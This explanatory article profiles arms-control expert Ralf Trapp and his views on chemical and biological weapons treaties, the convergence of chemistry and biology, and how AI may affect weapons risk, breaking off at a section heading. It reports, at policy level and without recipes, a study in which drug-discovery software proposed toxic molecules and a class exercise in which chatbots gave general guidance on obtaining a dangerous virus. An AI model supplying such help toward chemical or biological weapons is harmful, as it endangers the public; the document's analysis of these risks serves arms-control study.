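# Ralf Trapp on AI and the convergence of chemistry and biology in arms control

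## Who is Ralf Trapp, and what do the two weapons treaties require?

Ralf Trapp is a chemist and toxicologist who has worked on the control of chemical weapons since the 1980s, first as a technical adviser to treaty negotiators, then as an international official, and since 2006 as an independent consultant. Much of his work concerns how new science affects two treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans biological and toxin weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires its members to destroy them under international inspection. Trapp has argued since at least 2008 that chemistry and biology are merging in ways that matter for both treaties, and by 2020 he counted artificial intelligence (AI) among the technologies driving the merger.

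### Career

Trapp worked on chemical toxicology at the Academy of Sciences of the German Democratic Republic (GDR), or East Germany, from 1978 to 1990. *Ralf Trapp*, his profile page at the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) in Philadelphia, also lists him as a guest researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) from 1985 to 1987 and at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs in 1991 and 1992.

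Over the same period he advised diplomats at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where governments negotiated the CWC. According to the author note on Abbey's page for *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, he was with the East German delegation from 1983 to 1989 and with the delegation of reunified Germany for the final round in 1992.

In 1993, the year governments signed the CWC, Trapp joined the Technical Secretariat of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, where he stayed for 13 years. The OPCW carries out the treaty. Every state that joins the treaty is a member, the Secretariat employs the inspectors, and an Executive Council of member states takes up questions of compliance. According to the biography in Trapp and Tang's *Enhancing the Management and Enforcement of Compliance* (2021), he helped develop the inspection procedures and select and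 train the inspectors.

From 1998 to 2006 he was also secretary of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent experts who advise the Director-General on how developments in chemistry and neighbouring fields are likely to affect the treaty. In most of his later writing about new technology, he likewise starts from a legal obligation and asks how a scientific change affects it.

He has consulted for the OPCW, the United Nations, the European Commission and the International Committee of the Red Cross, among others. *Dr Ralf Trapp Joins ACL* (2014), a notice on the blog Arms Control Law, mentions projects to supply scientific advice to the BWC as well as the CWC, including studies by the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry.

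### Writings, and how little of them concerns AI

Trapp's published work mainly explains the CWC's legal and technical provisions, and he wrote much of it with Walter Krutzsch. The two produced commentaries on the treaty around the time of its signing, and then *Verification practice under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1999). The law professor Eric Myjer joined them for the largest of these books, *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014), which goes through the treaty and its annexes article by article. Its contents list credits Trapp alone with the chapters on Parts VI to IX of the Verification Annex. Those parts contain the rules for chemicals that the treaty lists by name and for other chemical plants, and new production methods put these rules under the most pressure. Lawyers use this work. For example, the writer of the Arms Control Law notice said he had relied heavily on the early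 commentaries for a book chapter.

The best introduction for new readers is a chapter Trapp wrote while still at the OPCW, in Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006). He asks whether the treaty is a Cold War "dinosaur" or a model for later agreements, and answers in his title that it is a "multilateral instrument with a future". In 2008 he published two short articles about substances on the border between chemistry and biology, both on the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Ralf Trapp* page. He has also written a report for the OPCW on its mission in Syria (2015) and studies of treaty compliance (2019 and, with Cheng Tang, 2021).

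None of these is mainly about AI. His fullest statement on it is the introduction to *21st Century Prometheus* (2020), a collection on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks that he edited with Maurizio Martellini of the University of Insubria in Italy. The introduction is about eighteen pages long and discusses AI in a handful of passages, alongside gene editing, 3D printing and cyberattack. Other people wrote the book's chapters on AI in warfare, autonomous weapons and disinformation. Trapp's own chapter is on chemical and biological risks.

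Nor did he have a visible part in the OPCW's later work on AI. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the report of a working group under the Scientific Advisory Board, traces the board's interest to 2012, when the board noted the growth of shared chemical databases. The board discussed applications of AI at a workshop in 2017 and gave the subject its own section in a 2018 report. All of this came after Trapp had left the secretary's post, and he is not among the 15 members or the invited speakers named in the 2026 report. His remarks on AI carry authority because he knows how the treaties work in practice. He is not a specialist in machine learning and has published no experiments on it.

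### Why there are two treaties

In his 2006 chapter for Thakur and Haru, Trapp writes that people in past centuries would have found the distinction between chemical and biological weapons arbitrary, since killing by poison and killing by disease seemed much the same. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 still treated the weapons together and banned the use of both in war. But it left states free to own them, and many powers filed reservations. Trapp connects the reservations with a policy of retaliation in kind, which gave every major power a reason to keep a stockpile.

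The separation came at the end of the 1960s. Armed forces had come to see germs as hard to predict and control on a battlefield, and governments were ready to give up biological weapons but not chemical ones. On a British proposal, the negotiators in Geneva decided to conclude a ban on biological and toxin weapons at once and keep negotiating on chemical weapons, which took until 1992. The division between the treaties thus reflects what generals and diplomats thought feasible around 1970. Trapp's later argument about convergence, the combined use of chemistry, biology, computing and engineering, is about what happens when science no longer fits that division.

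The BWC forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, retain or transfer biological and toxin weapons, and requires them to destroy any they have or divert them to peaceful purposes. A state may still hold a germ or toxin if the type and quantity are justified for protective, medical or other peaceful purposes. Members of the CWC agree "never under any circumstances" to do any of the same things with chemical weapons, and the treaty also explicitly bans their use. They must destroy existing stocks and the plants that made them. The CWC has 193 members, which makes it close to universal. C4ISRNET's *Leaders wrestle with a potent mix* (2024) reports that the OPCW has overseen the destruction of every stockpile those members declared.

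### The general purpose criterion

The CWC defines a chemical weapon largely by what its owner means to do with it, whereas most arms treaties define a weapon by physical features such as its range or calibre. Lawyers call the CWC's rule the general purpose criterion, and most of Trapp's thinking about new technology is based on it.

Article II of the treaty, in the text that OPCW publishes, starts from a very wide class. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its chemical action on life processes, whatever its origin or method of production. Every such chemical counts as a chemical weapon, and so does every precursor (an ingredient for making one), "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The treaty then names those purposes:

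- industry, agriculture, research, medicine and other peaceful work
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military uses that do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare
- law enforcement, including riot control

A peaceful intention is not enough, because the types and quantities of the chemical must also fit the purpose. A laboratory that claimed to need hundreds of tonnes of a poison for research would fail this requirement. The definition also covers munitions and equipment specifically designed to release toxic chemicals, even if they are empty and stored separately from the chemicals.

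Chlorine, for example, appears on none of the treaty's lists, and the chemical industry uses it in great quantities to make other products. Under the rule, a factory may lawfully hold a tank of chlorine for that purpose, but the same gas is a chemical weapon if soldiers release it to injure people. Martellini and Trapp cite the use of chlorine in the Syrian war as a striking example of killing with old and widely available technology.

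Trapp gives two reasons for the broad definition. Toxicity would have been a poor dividing line, because some chemicals that armies have used as weapons are also basic industrial materials. The negotiators also suspected that states were secretly developing agents that a closed list would have missed. The definition covers compounds that nobody had yet made in 1992. It would also cover a molecule that a chemist designs with AI, since it does not depend on how a chemical is discovered.

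### What the schedules add

Inspectors cannot measure what someone intends to do with a chemical, and they could not watch every toxic substance in world trade. The CWC therefore lists chemicals in three schedules, which governments and inspectors use to decide where to look first. Schedule 1 contains warfare agents such as sarin, and other chemicals with little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some commercial uses. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes on a large scale, such as phosgene, which was used as a weapon in the First World War and is now an ordinary industrial intermediate.

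The duties become lighter from Schedule 1 to Schedule 3. According to Trapp's 2006 chapter, a plant that makes Schedule 3 chemicals must be declared if its production exceeds 30 tonnes and can be inspected if it exceeds 200 tonnes. The negotiators set such thresholds with military stockpiles in mind, and Trapp points out that a terrorist group would need far less. Some plants that make unlisted organic chemicals must also be declared and can be inspected.

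The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention determine which chemicals are subject to routine declarations and inspections, but the ban covers any toxic chemical intended as a weapon. A new agent made for that purpose is therefore as illegal as sarin even if it isn't on the schedules, though it is much less likely to be declared. States can change the schedules through a simplified procedure for technical changes, without an amendment conference that could reopen the whole treaty. Trapp presents this as evidence that the drafters expected science to advance. In 2006, he was less sure that governments would be willing to use this flexibility.

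### Toxins, which fall under both treaties

A toxin is a poison that a living organism produces. Examples are ricin, from castor bean seeds, and saxitoxin, from cyanobacteria. The BWC covers toxins by name because they come from organisms. But toxins are not alive, so they cannot multiply or spread from one person to the next. They do harm through their chemical action on the body, which is how the CWC defines a toxic chemical. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* therefore treats toxin weapons as both chemical and biological.

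Ricin and saxitoxin are the only toxins in Schedule 1 of the CWC. The treaty covers the rest only through its general purpose criterion. Chemists can make many toxins without the organism, and both treaties cover these synthetic copies too. Toxins were an early case of the overlap that now interests Trapp, and the drafters dealt with it by letting both bans apply.

### Inspectors for one treaty only

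The two treaties differ most in verification. Under the CWC, each state declares its chemical weapons, the plants that made them and the relevant parts of its civilian industry. OPCW inspectors then check the declared weapons sites and a share of the industrial ones. By mid-2005, according to Trapp's chapter, they had made more than 1,800 inspections in 65 countries, over 1,000 of them at sites connected with chemical weapons. A member that suspects another of hiding something can ask for clarification or demand a short-notice challenge inspection at any place, which the other state has no right to refuse. Serious cases can go to the United Nations Security Council.

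Trapp acknowledges that the routine system depends considerably on the information states submit and on a presumption that they are honest. The provisions for clarification and challenge are for cases where that presumption fails.

The BWC has no inspectors and no counterpart to the OPCW. In the opening chapter of Thakur and Haru, Ramesh Thakur traces this weakness to 1972, when biological weapons seemed to have little military use and strict checks seemed less urgent. A review conference in 2022 ended a 21-year deadlock by putting verification back on the agenda and setting up a working group. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) records that most of the group's draft report had been agreed by August 2026, with one session left, in December. However, the draft's passages on verification dealt with what further discussions might cover, so adopting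 the report would not create an inspectorate. The Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding".

The group has also discussed a standing body for scientific advice. CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025) describes one proposal modelled on the CWC's Scientific Advisory Board, so the BWC may yet acquire something like the institution that Trapp served in The Hague. For now, a state that suspects a neighbour of making ricin for war can turn to the OPCW's inspectors, but there is no such body for a state that suspects work on anthrax. The United Nations Secretary-General can investigate reports that someone has used a biological weapon, but has no power to make routine checks on the laboratories where one might be made.

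## Why does he think the merging of chemistry and biology strains the treaties?

Trapp thinks the two treaties still ban the right things, but he worries about how governments apply them. The CWC's negotiators designed its declarations and inspections around known warfare agents and large chemical plants, and the BWC has no inspections. As chemistry and biology merge, more of the work that could lead to a weapon takes place in laboratories and small plants that neither treaty's routine procedures cover.

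He made this case most fully in *Advances in Science and Technology and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, an article in the March 2008 issue of the Arms Control Association's magazine, *Arms Control Today*. The convention's members were about to hold their second review conference, and he wanted them to discuss the issue there.

### The argument of 2008

Trapp writes that researchers had mapped the human genome and learned a great deal about proteins, so they understood much better how chemicals act on the body. They were also bringing computing and engineering methods into their work. In chemistry, machines could now make and screen compounds automatically, which let a laboratory assess vast numbers of new structures. Trapp expects benefits from these advances, including new medicines and better pest control. But a laboratory that can quickly find compounds with strong effects on the body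 can also find harmful ones, and he concludes that chemists can now create new warfare agents far faster than before.

Manufacturing was changing as well. Many chemical companies had installed multipurpose equipment that let them switch products at short notice, so a lawful plant could also serve as standby capacity for a weapons programme. Some had begun to use microreactors, very small reactors that make hazardous chemicals safer to produce. Trapp notes that a weapons plant using microreactors would show fewer of the outward signs that identify a traditional one. The industry was also moving into countries with little experience of regulating chemicals.

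He concludes that fielding a new chemical weapon now takes less time and effort, particularly in the early stages, while the ability to detect such work has hardly improved. A state could therefore stay close to the limits of the CWC and then break out of it quickly.

Trapp's point applies only to the "early stages" of developing a weapon. A state that has discovered a new agent must still produce it in quantity, keep it stable in storage, find a way to disperse it and protect its own troops. Trapp did not think that science had removed these obstacles. He also did not think that terrorists, who can ignore some of them, would gain much from new chemistry. In his view, they depend more on access to existing toxic materials.

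Trapp defended this position a few weeks later against Jonathan Tucker, an American specialist in chemical and biological weapons. Tucker (2008) saw a shift from risks based on materials to risks based on knowledge, since machines could turn a DNA sequence stored in a computer into a working virus. Looking 10 or 20 years ahead, he worried about "biohackers" and disaffected scientists. In *We may not have the right tools to control the emerging threat*, Trapp (2008) agreed that the danger deserved attention but thought it was limited and its effects more local than people sometimes suggest. He was more concerned that states might divert new discoveries, and that some treaty members had exploited ambiguities in their obligations.

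### What he asked of the CWC

Trapp explains that the obvious response to a new agent, adding it to the treaty's schedules, works badly for compounds that also have medical or commercial uses. Schedule 1 controls are so tight that listing such a compound there would severely hamper its legitimate use. Schedules 2 and 3 have such high thresholds for declaration and inspection that many new compounds "would simply fall through the net". But if states don't update the schedules, inspectors may keep checking for the weapons of the past.

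He therefore wanted more frequent and more effective inspections at "other chemical production facilities", the treaty's term for plants that make unlisted organic chemicals. He also wanted states to strengthen the general purpose criterion in their own laws, and to encourage industry and researchers to govern themselves. Some of his other requests were for using science to support the treaty. For example, he wanted the OPCW to quickly develop the ability to analyse biomedical samples, because not yet having it weakened investigations of alleged attacks.

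Trapp doubted that governments would go far with the proposed inspections. Some developing countries saw them as an attempt to control their use of chemical technology and to shift the burden of verification onto them. Negotiations on a verification agreement for the BWC had also failed in 2001, and he could not see how the CWC's members would extend their inspections into the industries that agreement would have covered without meeting similar resistance. He thought a review conference might fail if it attempted too much.

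By April he was writing more bluntly that the rules for other chemical production facilities were the only tool in the CWC that could provide transparency in this field, yet the treaty "was never designed" for the kinds of facilities those rules would have to cover. The arms control analyst Alan Pearson agreed in a reply (Pearson, 2008). He thought that chemical weapons were becoming more like biological ones, with so many possible agents that controlling them one by one could no longer work.

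### Bioregulators and the law enforcement clause

Trapp, Tucker, Pearson and the Norwegian defence scientist Pal Aas debated Tucker's article "The Body's Own Bioweapons" in a roundtable in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The article was about bioregulators, the molecules that control functions such as sleep, mood and blood pressure. Many of them are peptides, short chains of the same building blocks that make up proteins. According to the Bulletin's *Ralf Trapp* page, Trapp responded that the title could just as easily have been "the body's own chemical weapons". Both titles fit because bioregulators come from living things but act as chemicals.

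States were interested in bioregulators and similar drugs mainly as incapacitants, agents meant to disable people without killing them. On the traditional reading, the CWC's exception for law enforcement covers only tear gas and other riot control agents. Some governments read it more broadly, and a few cited it to defend lethal injection. In his *Arms Control Today* article, Trapp writes that, under a broad reading, inspectors might find a new chemical weapon in development or even in storage, and the state could claim that it was for the police.

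He also rejects the idea of a non-lethal toxic chemical. Whether a drug kills depends on the dose, the people exposed, and how and where someone releases it. Soldiers could also use an incapacitant to make people easier targets for guns and artillery.

Aas (2008) thought that the development of incapacitants was closely linked to scientific progress, and wondered how Trapp could regard it as a legal problem. In *Defining legal boundaries for incapacitating weapons*, Trapp (2008) answered that the search for safe incapacitants was old, and that new science only made it more likely to produce candidates. The CWC would ban any such agent as a weapon, but it was unclear how much the law enforcement clause allowed, and states needed to settle that "even without new scientific discoveries".

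A new technology can make a gap in a treaty more tempting to exploit, but a better inspection method will not close the gap if governments disagree about what the treaty allows. Trapp was not sure that states had given up the traditional, narrow reading of the law enforcement clause, which limits police to riot control agents. Pearson pointed out that this reading might not exclude a powerful anaesthetic related to the drug used in the Moscow theatre siege, because the anaesthetic might itself qualify as a riot control agent. Pearson preferred to agree on criteria for any law enforcement chemical. The 2008 review conference left the matter open. In December 2021 the CWC's members decided by vote that law enforcement does not justify the use of aerosols of drugs that act on the central nervous system.

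### An example: a drug made by living cells

Suppose a company uses engineered cells to make a few kilograms a year of a peptide bioregulator for a new medicine, and the substance is toxic in higher doses. The CWC's general purpose criterion covers the substance even though cells make it, but the company's work is lawful because its purpose is medical and the quantity suits that purpose. If a government diverted the substance to a weapon, it would violate the CWC, and probably the BWC too. The Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique's *Technological convergence* (2013), the report of a seminar in Paris, notes that some toxins and bioregulators fall under both treaties.

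The BWC has no inspectors. The substance is not on the CWC's schedules, so only the rules for other chemical production facilities could bring the plant into that treaty's routine system of declarations and inspections. These rules cover chemicals "produced by synthesis". The Royal Society's *The Chemical Weapons Convention and convergent trends in science and technology* (2013) reports that some states take this phrase to exclude biotechnological processes. On their reading, the company would not have to declare the plant.

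Even if everyone accepted that cells can perform a synthesis, this plant would still not be subject to inspection. The thresholds are set in tonnes, and the Royal Society notes that a few kilograms would fall below them. That amount would also fall below them if the company made the identical molecule by ordinary chemistry, without cells. Tucker (2010), in *The convergence of biology and chemistry*, found that the CWC's routine inspections miss both biological production and the chemical synthesis of most natural toxins.

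Another CWC member could still demand a challenge inspection, but it would first need a reason to suspect a weapons programme, and routine declarations would not provide one. National authorities are responsible for day-to-day control of the plant. A company that made a bacterium or virus instead would be outside the CWC's inspections, because these do harm by infection and belong under the BWC.

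### What the 2020 introduction adds

Computing was one item in Trapp's 2008 account of how biology was changing, but by 2020 it had a much larger place. Martellini and Trapp's introduction to *21st Century Prometheus* describes convergence as a combination of methods from many disciplines, including mathematical modelling, 3D printing, robotics, the folding of DNA into tiny structures, and new ways of analysing very large datasets, such as deep learning and AI. AI is one of several tools, used here to find patterns in the data that automated laboratories produce.

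In the introduction, Martellini and Trapp also argue that scientific progress can be non-linear, because a chance discovery or a leap in understanding may suddenly remove an obstacle that has held up a whole field. They think such leaps are more likely when people combine disciplines for the first time. A method from computing may make a hard chemistry problem easy, and the solution may then open up further work in biology. Sudden advances are harder to handle than steady ones under a treaty that its members review every five years.

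Martellini and Trapp do not try to measure this effect. They give convergence itself as an example of a field where leaps are likely, and they attribute the expectation of a revolution in the life sciences to "many". Later events lend that expectation some support. When researchers published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19, vaccine developers began work from the data alone, and a Swiss laboratory had reconstructed the virus 33 days later. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, attribute this speed to the interplay of sequencing, open databases, software and chemical DNA synthesis. None of these was new in 2020, but together they greatly reduced the need for a physical sample.

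### The pitfalls of horizon scanning

If advances can come suddenly, governments need early warning. Martellini and Trapp recommend formal reviews of new science before it leaves the laboratory and spreads. They call this "horizon screening" (more commonly "horizon scanning") and explain how it can go wrong.

Hype is one danger, because expectations of a technology tend to peak before anyone knows what it can do, and an assessment made at that point may be exaggerated or misleading. The choice of technologies to worry about can also be somewhat arbitrary while they are all changing quickly. Reviewers may forget that a new method has to compete with mature ones that already have markets and a record of working. Many methods also depend on tacit knowledge, the practical skill gained by doing. A government that overlooks these points may produce what Martellini and Trapp call a "knee-jerk" regulation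 and regret it later.

They also see the opposite failing, since regulators tend to adapt slowly in practice. The introduction gives no rule for deciding when the evidence is strong enough to act on, which is the hardest part of the problem. One partial answer is to review the same technologies every few years, as a series of workshops in Switzerland has done.

### The Spiez workshops

Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, began the workshops in October 2014 with the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich. They deal with "chemistry making biology and biology making chemistry", according to Spiez Laboratory's *Spiez CONVERGENCE*, and with what it could mean for arms control if industry adopts such methods. University researchers and people from companies of all sizes present their work to government officials and arms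 control specialists. The organisers choose subjects that could affect the treaties. Further workshops followed in 2016, 2018, 2021, 2022 and 2024. Spiez Laboratory's *Spiez CONVERGENCE* (2026) adds export controls to the subjects.

Trapp co-wrote Smallwood, Trapp and colleagues (2013), *Impact of scientific developments on the Chemical Weapons Convention (IUPAC Technical Report)*, which reports on a forerunner of the series, a workshop held in Spiez in February 2012. Schmidt and Mogl (2016) list him as one of four session chairs in *Spiez CONVERGENCE 2016*, the organisers' summary of the second meeting in the series, but do not attribute any view to him. His contribution to the discussions is otherwise undocumented, and credit for the findings belongs to the workshops.

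The 2016 workshop found that most of the developments it reviewed affected how states carry out the treaties, and fewer affected what the treaties cover. For example, plants that make highly potent drug ingredients resemble in many ways the facilities that the CWC allows for Schedule 1 chemicals, but they generally produce too little to reach the threshold for declaration. The workshop also found that automated equipment had cut the time for making certain complex sugars from months to hours.

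Other findings were reassuring. The participants judged that gene drives (genetic changes that spread through a whole population) were of "probably modest" relevance to weapons. They found that a lack of tacit knowledge still hindered terrorists and other non-state groups, though it would not stop them from making crude weapons. Schmidt and Mogl warned against hype and called for proportionate policy responses, much as Martellini and Trapp did four years later.

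The history of 3D printing supports this. People in arms control had feared that printers would let buyers make specialised equipment for weapons production at home and so get around export controls. In 2018 the workshop found that only industrial machines in expert hands could make parts of the necessary quality, and that printing could not compete with ordinary sheet metal work. By 2022, according to Brackmann and colleagues, the technology had still not developed as feared. An export rule written at the height of the concern would have been the kind of hasty regulation Martellini and Trapp describe.

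Interest in software grew over the same years. Mogl and Schmidt (2018), in *Spiez CONVERGENCE 2018*, report that discussion had moved since 2014 from materials and equipment towards information, automation and remote manufacturing. One example is the "cloud laboratory", where robots carry out experiments that a scientist elsewhere sends as instructions over the internet. The workshop also discussed AI programs that predict how chemical reactions will perform and suggest structures with improved properties, and it called for reliable safeguards. An invitation to the 2021 meeting led a drug company to test whether its software could also predict toxic molecules. The next section describes that experiment.

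Martellini and Trapp also write of a shift "from materials and equipment to information". The wording is so close to the 2018 summary's that the workshops may well have influenced the introduction, though Tucker had made a similar point in 2008. The idea was common among specialists by 2020, and Trapp was one of those who developed it.

### Who reviews the science for each treaty

The workshops are informal, and their findings are not binding. Formal review works differently under the two treaties. Article VIII of the CWC requires the conference of its members to review relevant science and to have the Director-General set up the Scientific Advisory Board. The board's 25 members do not represent their governments. The board can form temporary working groups. One on the convergence of chemistry and biology first met in November 2011, and the board asked it to examine the phrase "produced by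 synthesis".

The board can only advise, and much depends on what governments ask it. Trapp spoke about convergence and the CWC at the 2013 Paris seminar. The meeting's rules kept speakers anonymous, so none of the views in the Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique's report can be credited to him. One view is that officials must word questions to the board carefully, or they will get a purely scientific answer. Another is that scientists cannot decide whether the two treaties should themselves converge, because that is a political choice.

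Article XII of the BWC required the first review conference to take new science into account. Later conferences have done the same, and have repeatedly confirmed that the ban covers new agents, whether natural or synthetic. But the BWC has no standing body to do the scientific work. Its reviews have relied on papers from individual governments, and according to the Paris report, most of these describe general trends and give too little attention to specific problems for the treaty. Brackmann and colleagues wrote in 2022 that many proposals for a proper review process were under consideration but none had consensus.

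That was still broadly the position in late 2026, although the proposals had become more detailed. UNIDIR (2026), a report from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research on meetings held that August, describes a two-part design. Any member state could take part in an open-ended body, and a smaller committee would do the technical work and write the reports. The experts at the meetings agreed that the mechanism should be strictly advisory. In September, with only the working group's December session left, the institute still called the mechanism "proposed".

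## How far does he think AI changes the risk of new weapons?

In 2020, Trapp expected AI to change the risk a good deal, but he did not think it removed the main obstacles to making a chemical or biological weapon. He and Martellini made this argument in their introduction to *21st Century Prometheus*, before ChatGPT and most of the design software that now causes concern existed.

### From materials to information

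Governments have traditionally tried to control these weapons by controlling physical things, such as toxic chemicals, germs and production equipment. Martellini and Trapp think the danger lies more and more in information, a shift they call the "dematerialization" of the threat. They suggest, as a "theoretical possibility", that storing and analysing huge amounts of data with AI could make the physical material "less essential".

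Their example is a cyberattack with a computer worm like Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Such a worm could disable a country's critical infrastructure even where the computers are not connected to the internet. Martellini and Trapp also mention cyberattacks on plants that hold dangerous materials, which could release a toxic chemical that the attacker never had to make or buy. The claim is harder to apply to a weapon made from a poison or a germ, which has to exist physically before it can hurt anyone. Information can replace only some of the earlier work, such as obtaining a sample.

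They also say that capabilities are spreading. Gene editing and 3D printing have become widely available, companies sell complex biological molecules over the internet, and "cloud manufacturing" lets a customer order custom-made chemicals or biological products from a distant plant. Each lowers a barrier that kept certain experiments or products out of most people's reach.

Martellini and Trapp discuss AI mainly as a way to make sense of complicated data. They write that new tools can analyse it "in ways that the human brain itself is not able to master", and they expect this to change drastically how the risks evolve. They think it will help people who manage the risks but also create new vulnerabilities. They do not explain how better analysis would lead to a weapon, but Trapp's 2008 article suggests one way. A laboratory that screens vast numbers of compounds produces more results than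 its chemists can read, and AI could pick out the few with the strongest effects on the body.

### What still stands in the way

Martellini and Trapp also write that new discoveries "don't automatically result in new types of weapons". People still need to understand the theory and have tacit knowledge, though tacit knowledge may become easier to acquire. The introduction cites a 2011 study for the US National Academies, which listed the transfer of tacit knowledge over the internet among the possible effects of better computing and communications.

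Other limits come from how science works as an institution. Research organisations obey laws, funders decide which projects go ahead, and the achievements society rewards affect what scientists want to work on. Scientists also have to document their methods and publish their results so that others can repeat them. These constraints may reduce the number of harmful discoveries that ordinary research produces, but they apply mostly to people who work in the open. A secret state programme has its own money and does not publish, and a terrorist group ignores the law.

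The sect Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995. Martellini and Trapp treat the attack as an early sign that a private group with enough time and money could acquire such a weapon. The sect built a small production line for the nerve agent but never developed an effective way to disperse it.

### The toxic-molecule study of 2022

The best-known test of what AI can contribute came soon after the book. Fabio Urbina and colleagues at the drug company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals worked with Spiez Laboratory and King's College London on a thought experiment for the 2021 Spiez meeting, to see whether their drug-discovery software could also propose highly toxic molecules. It produced 40,000 candidates within six hours, according to Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament*, a compendium hosted by SIPRI.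 These included the nerve agent VX and other known warfare agents. Many were new, and the software predicted that some of the new ones would be more toxic than VX.

Nobody made any of the new molecules, so their toxicity is only a prediction. Urbina's team withheld the list for security reasons, which means other scientists cannot check it.

The chemist Marc-Michael Blum, who wrote the compendium's section on chemical weapons, responded to the study in 2022 with a comment titled "No chemical killer AI (yet)". Critics of the study object that anyone who wanted to use such a molecule would first have to find out how to make it and then test it, and it might not work. Existing agents are already toxic enough, so the effort would probably be wasted.

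The investor Vijay Pande dismissed the study. He argued that molecules are easily toxic, which is part of what makes drug design hard, so AI finding more toxic ones was neither new nor frightening. Blum calls this misleading. A warfare agent needs both extreme toxicity and physical properties that suit a weapon, and the states that had chemical weapons in the Cold War stockpiled fewer than ten agents in significant quantities. Blum infers that an effective chemical weapon may be as hard to design as an effective drug. If he is right, software that predicts toxicity solves only part of the problem, but software that becomes good at designing drugs may also help with the rest.

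The study supports the first half of Martellini and Trapp's argument. A company with no interest in weapons had software relevant to them, and an inspector searching its laboratory for dangerous chemicals would have found nothing unusual.

In January 2025 Filippa Lentzos, who wrote the compendium's section on biological weapons, wrote that no data showed that AI could design harmful proteins or more dangerous pathogens. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) reports that by September 2026 scientists had used AI to produce novel viruses. A novel virus is not in itself a weapon, but Lentzos's point about the lack of data is now weaker.

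### Can AI replace practical skill?

Lentzos's argument about what happens after the design stage has held up better. She thinks the difficulties in making a biological weapon come when a programme tries to process an organism and produce it in quantity, because living organisms evolve and react to the way people handle them. People learn to solve these problems only through long trial and error. She thinks many people wrongly assume that biological weapons are like nuclear ones, for which obtaining the fissile material is the hardest part and the rest is relatively straightforward. Germs are much easier to obtain, so these people conclude that biological weapons must be easy to make. She argues that more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded if the work were easy.

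Martellini and Trapp call this same obstacle tacit knowledge. AI might weaken it by coaching people who lack the skill. In 2023, undergraduates in a class exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked chatbots how someone might obtain a dangerous virus, and got general guidance within an hour. The exercise drew wide attention, politicians soon took up the concern, and that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain included it in its declaration. Lentzos calls this period one of "hyperbole", because few of the reports and statements mentioned how uncertain the risk was.

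Blum discusses a 2018 case in which a supporter of Islamic State in Germany, who had no laboratory experience, made small amounts of ricin with instructions that contacts in Tunisia sent him through a messaging service. Blum thinks an AI system could in principle have given similar instructions. Police arrested the man before he could carry out an attack, and Blum doubts that much of the toxin would have survived the explosion he planned. Islamic State itself had far greater resources and made sulfur mustard, but it was of poor quality and the group never used it with much success. In both cases the difficulty was turning a toxic substance into a weapon.

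Automation might reduce the need for skill more than advice does. The OPCW's working group on AI studied this question in 2025. The Scientific Advisory Board had held a workshop on AI in chemistry in June 2022 and then urged the OPCW to follow the field closely. The Director-General consulted ten outside experts in April 2024 and announced the working group in July. The group met three times and heard 26 presentations.

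In its March 2026 report, the group warns that tools for planning chemical synthesis and predicting toxicity could let people design or modify toxic chemicals with less expertise and in less time. It gives particular attention to the combination of AI with automated laboratories, some of which scientists can operate remotely. Because such laboratories depend less on their users' tacit knowledge, they could change the signs by which inspectors and intelligence agencies recognise a weapons programme. Most are still in advanced research settings, but commercial and modular equipment is making them easier to acquire.

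The group wants the OPCW to monitor the field and draw up a list of warning signs for national authorities, such as someone acquiring toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason. It also notes that misuse can be accidental, for example when people rely too heavily on the software's output. Its other recommendations cover outreach to companies and scientists, support for member states, and the OPCW's own use of AI.

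These findings are the most serious challenge to the 2020 argument, since tacit knowledge was the first obstacle that Martellini and Trapp named. They wrote about AI as a way to analyse data and did not discuss chatbots that could guide a beginner. But a robot that makes a compound replaces the skill needed at only one stage, and Aum Shinrikyo and Islamic State lacked the skill to disperse an agent effectively, which such a robot does not supply.

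### Why states may gain more than terrorists

In 2008 Trapp was more worried about states than about terrorists, and Blum reaches a similar conclusion about AI. A terrorist group has few resources and is unlikely to spend them on inventing a new agent. A state can set up a company that appears to use AI to develop drugs. It can also buy a struggling start-up, perhaps without the staff realising what their work is for. Export controls are poorly suited to preventing this, because transfers of software and know-how may look harmless.

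A small programme for assassinations or sabotage is easy to hide, but a programme for war is much harder to hide because the state has to fill and store munitions and train its troops. AI does not change that, and Blum thinks the CWC's inspections can work well at these stages.

Blum expects states that break the rules to prefer irritants and incapacitants over highly lethal agents, because other governments respond less firmly to these. AI could help them develop such substances under the cover of riot control or medicine. Trapp had a similar fear in 2008, when he warned about broad readings of the law enforcement clause.

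### Does AI get too much attention?

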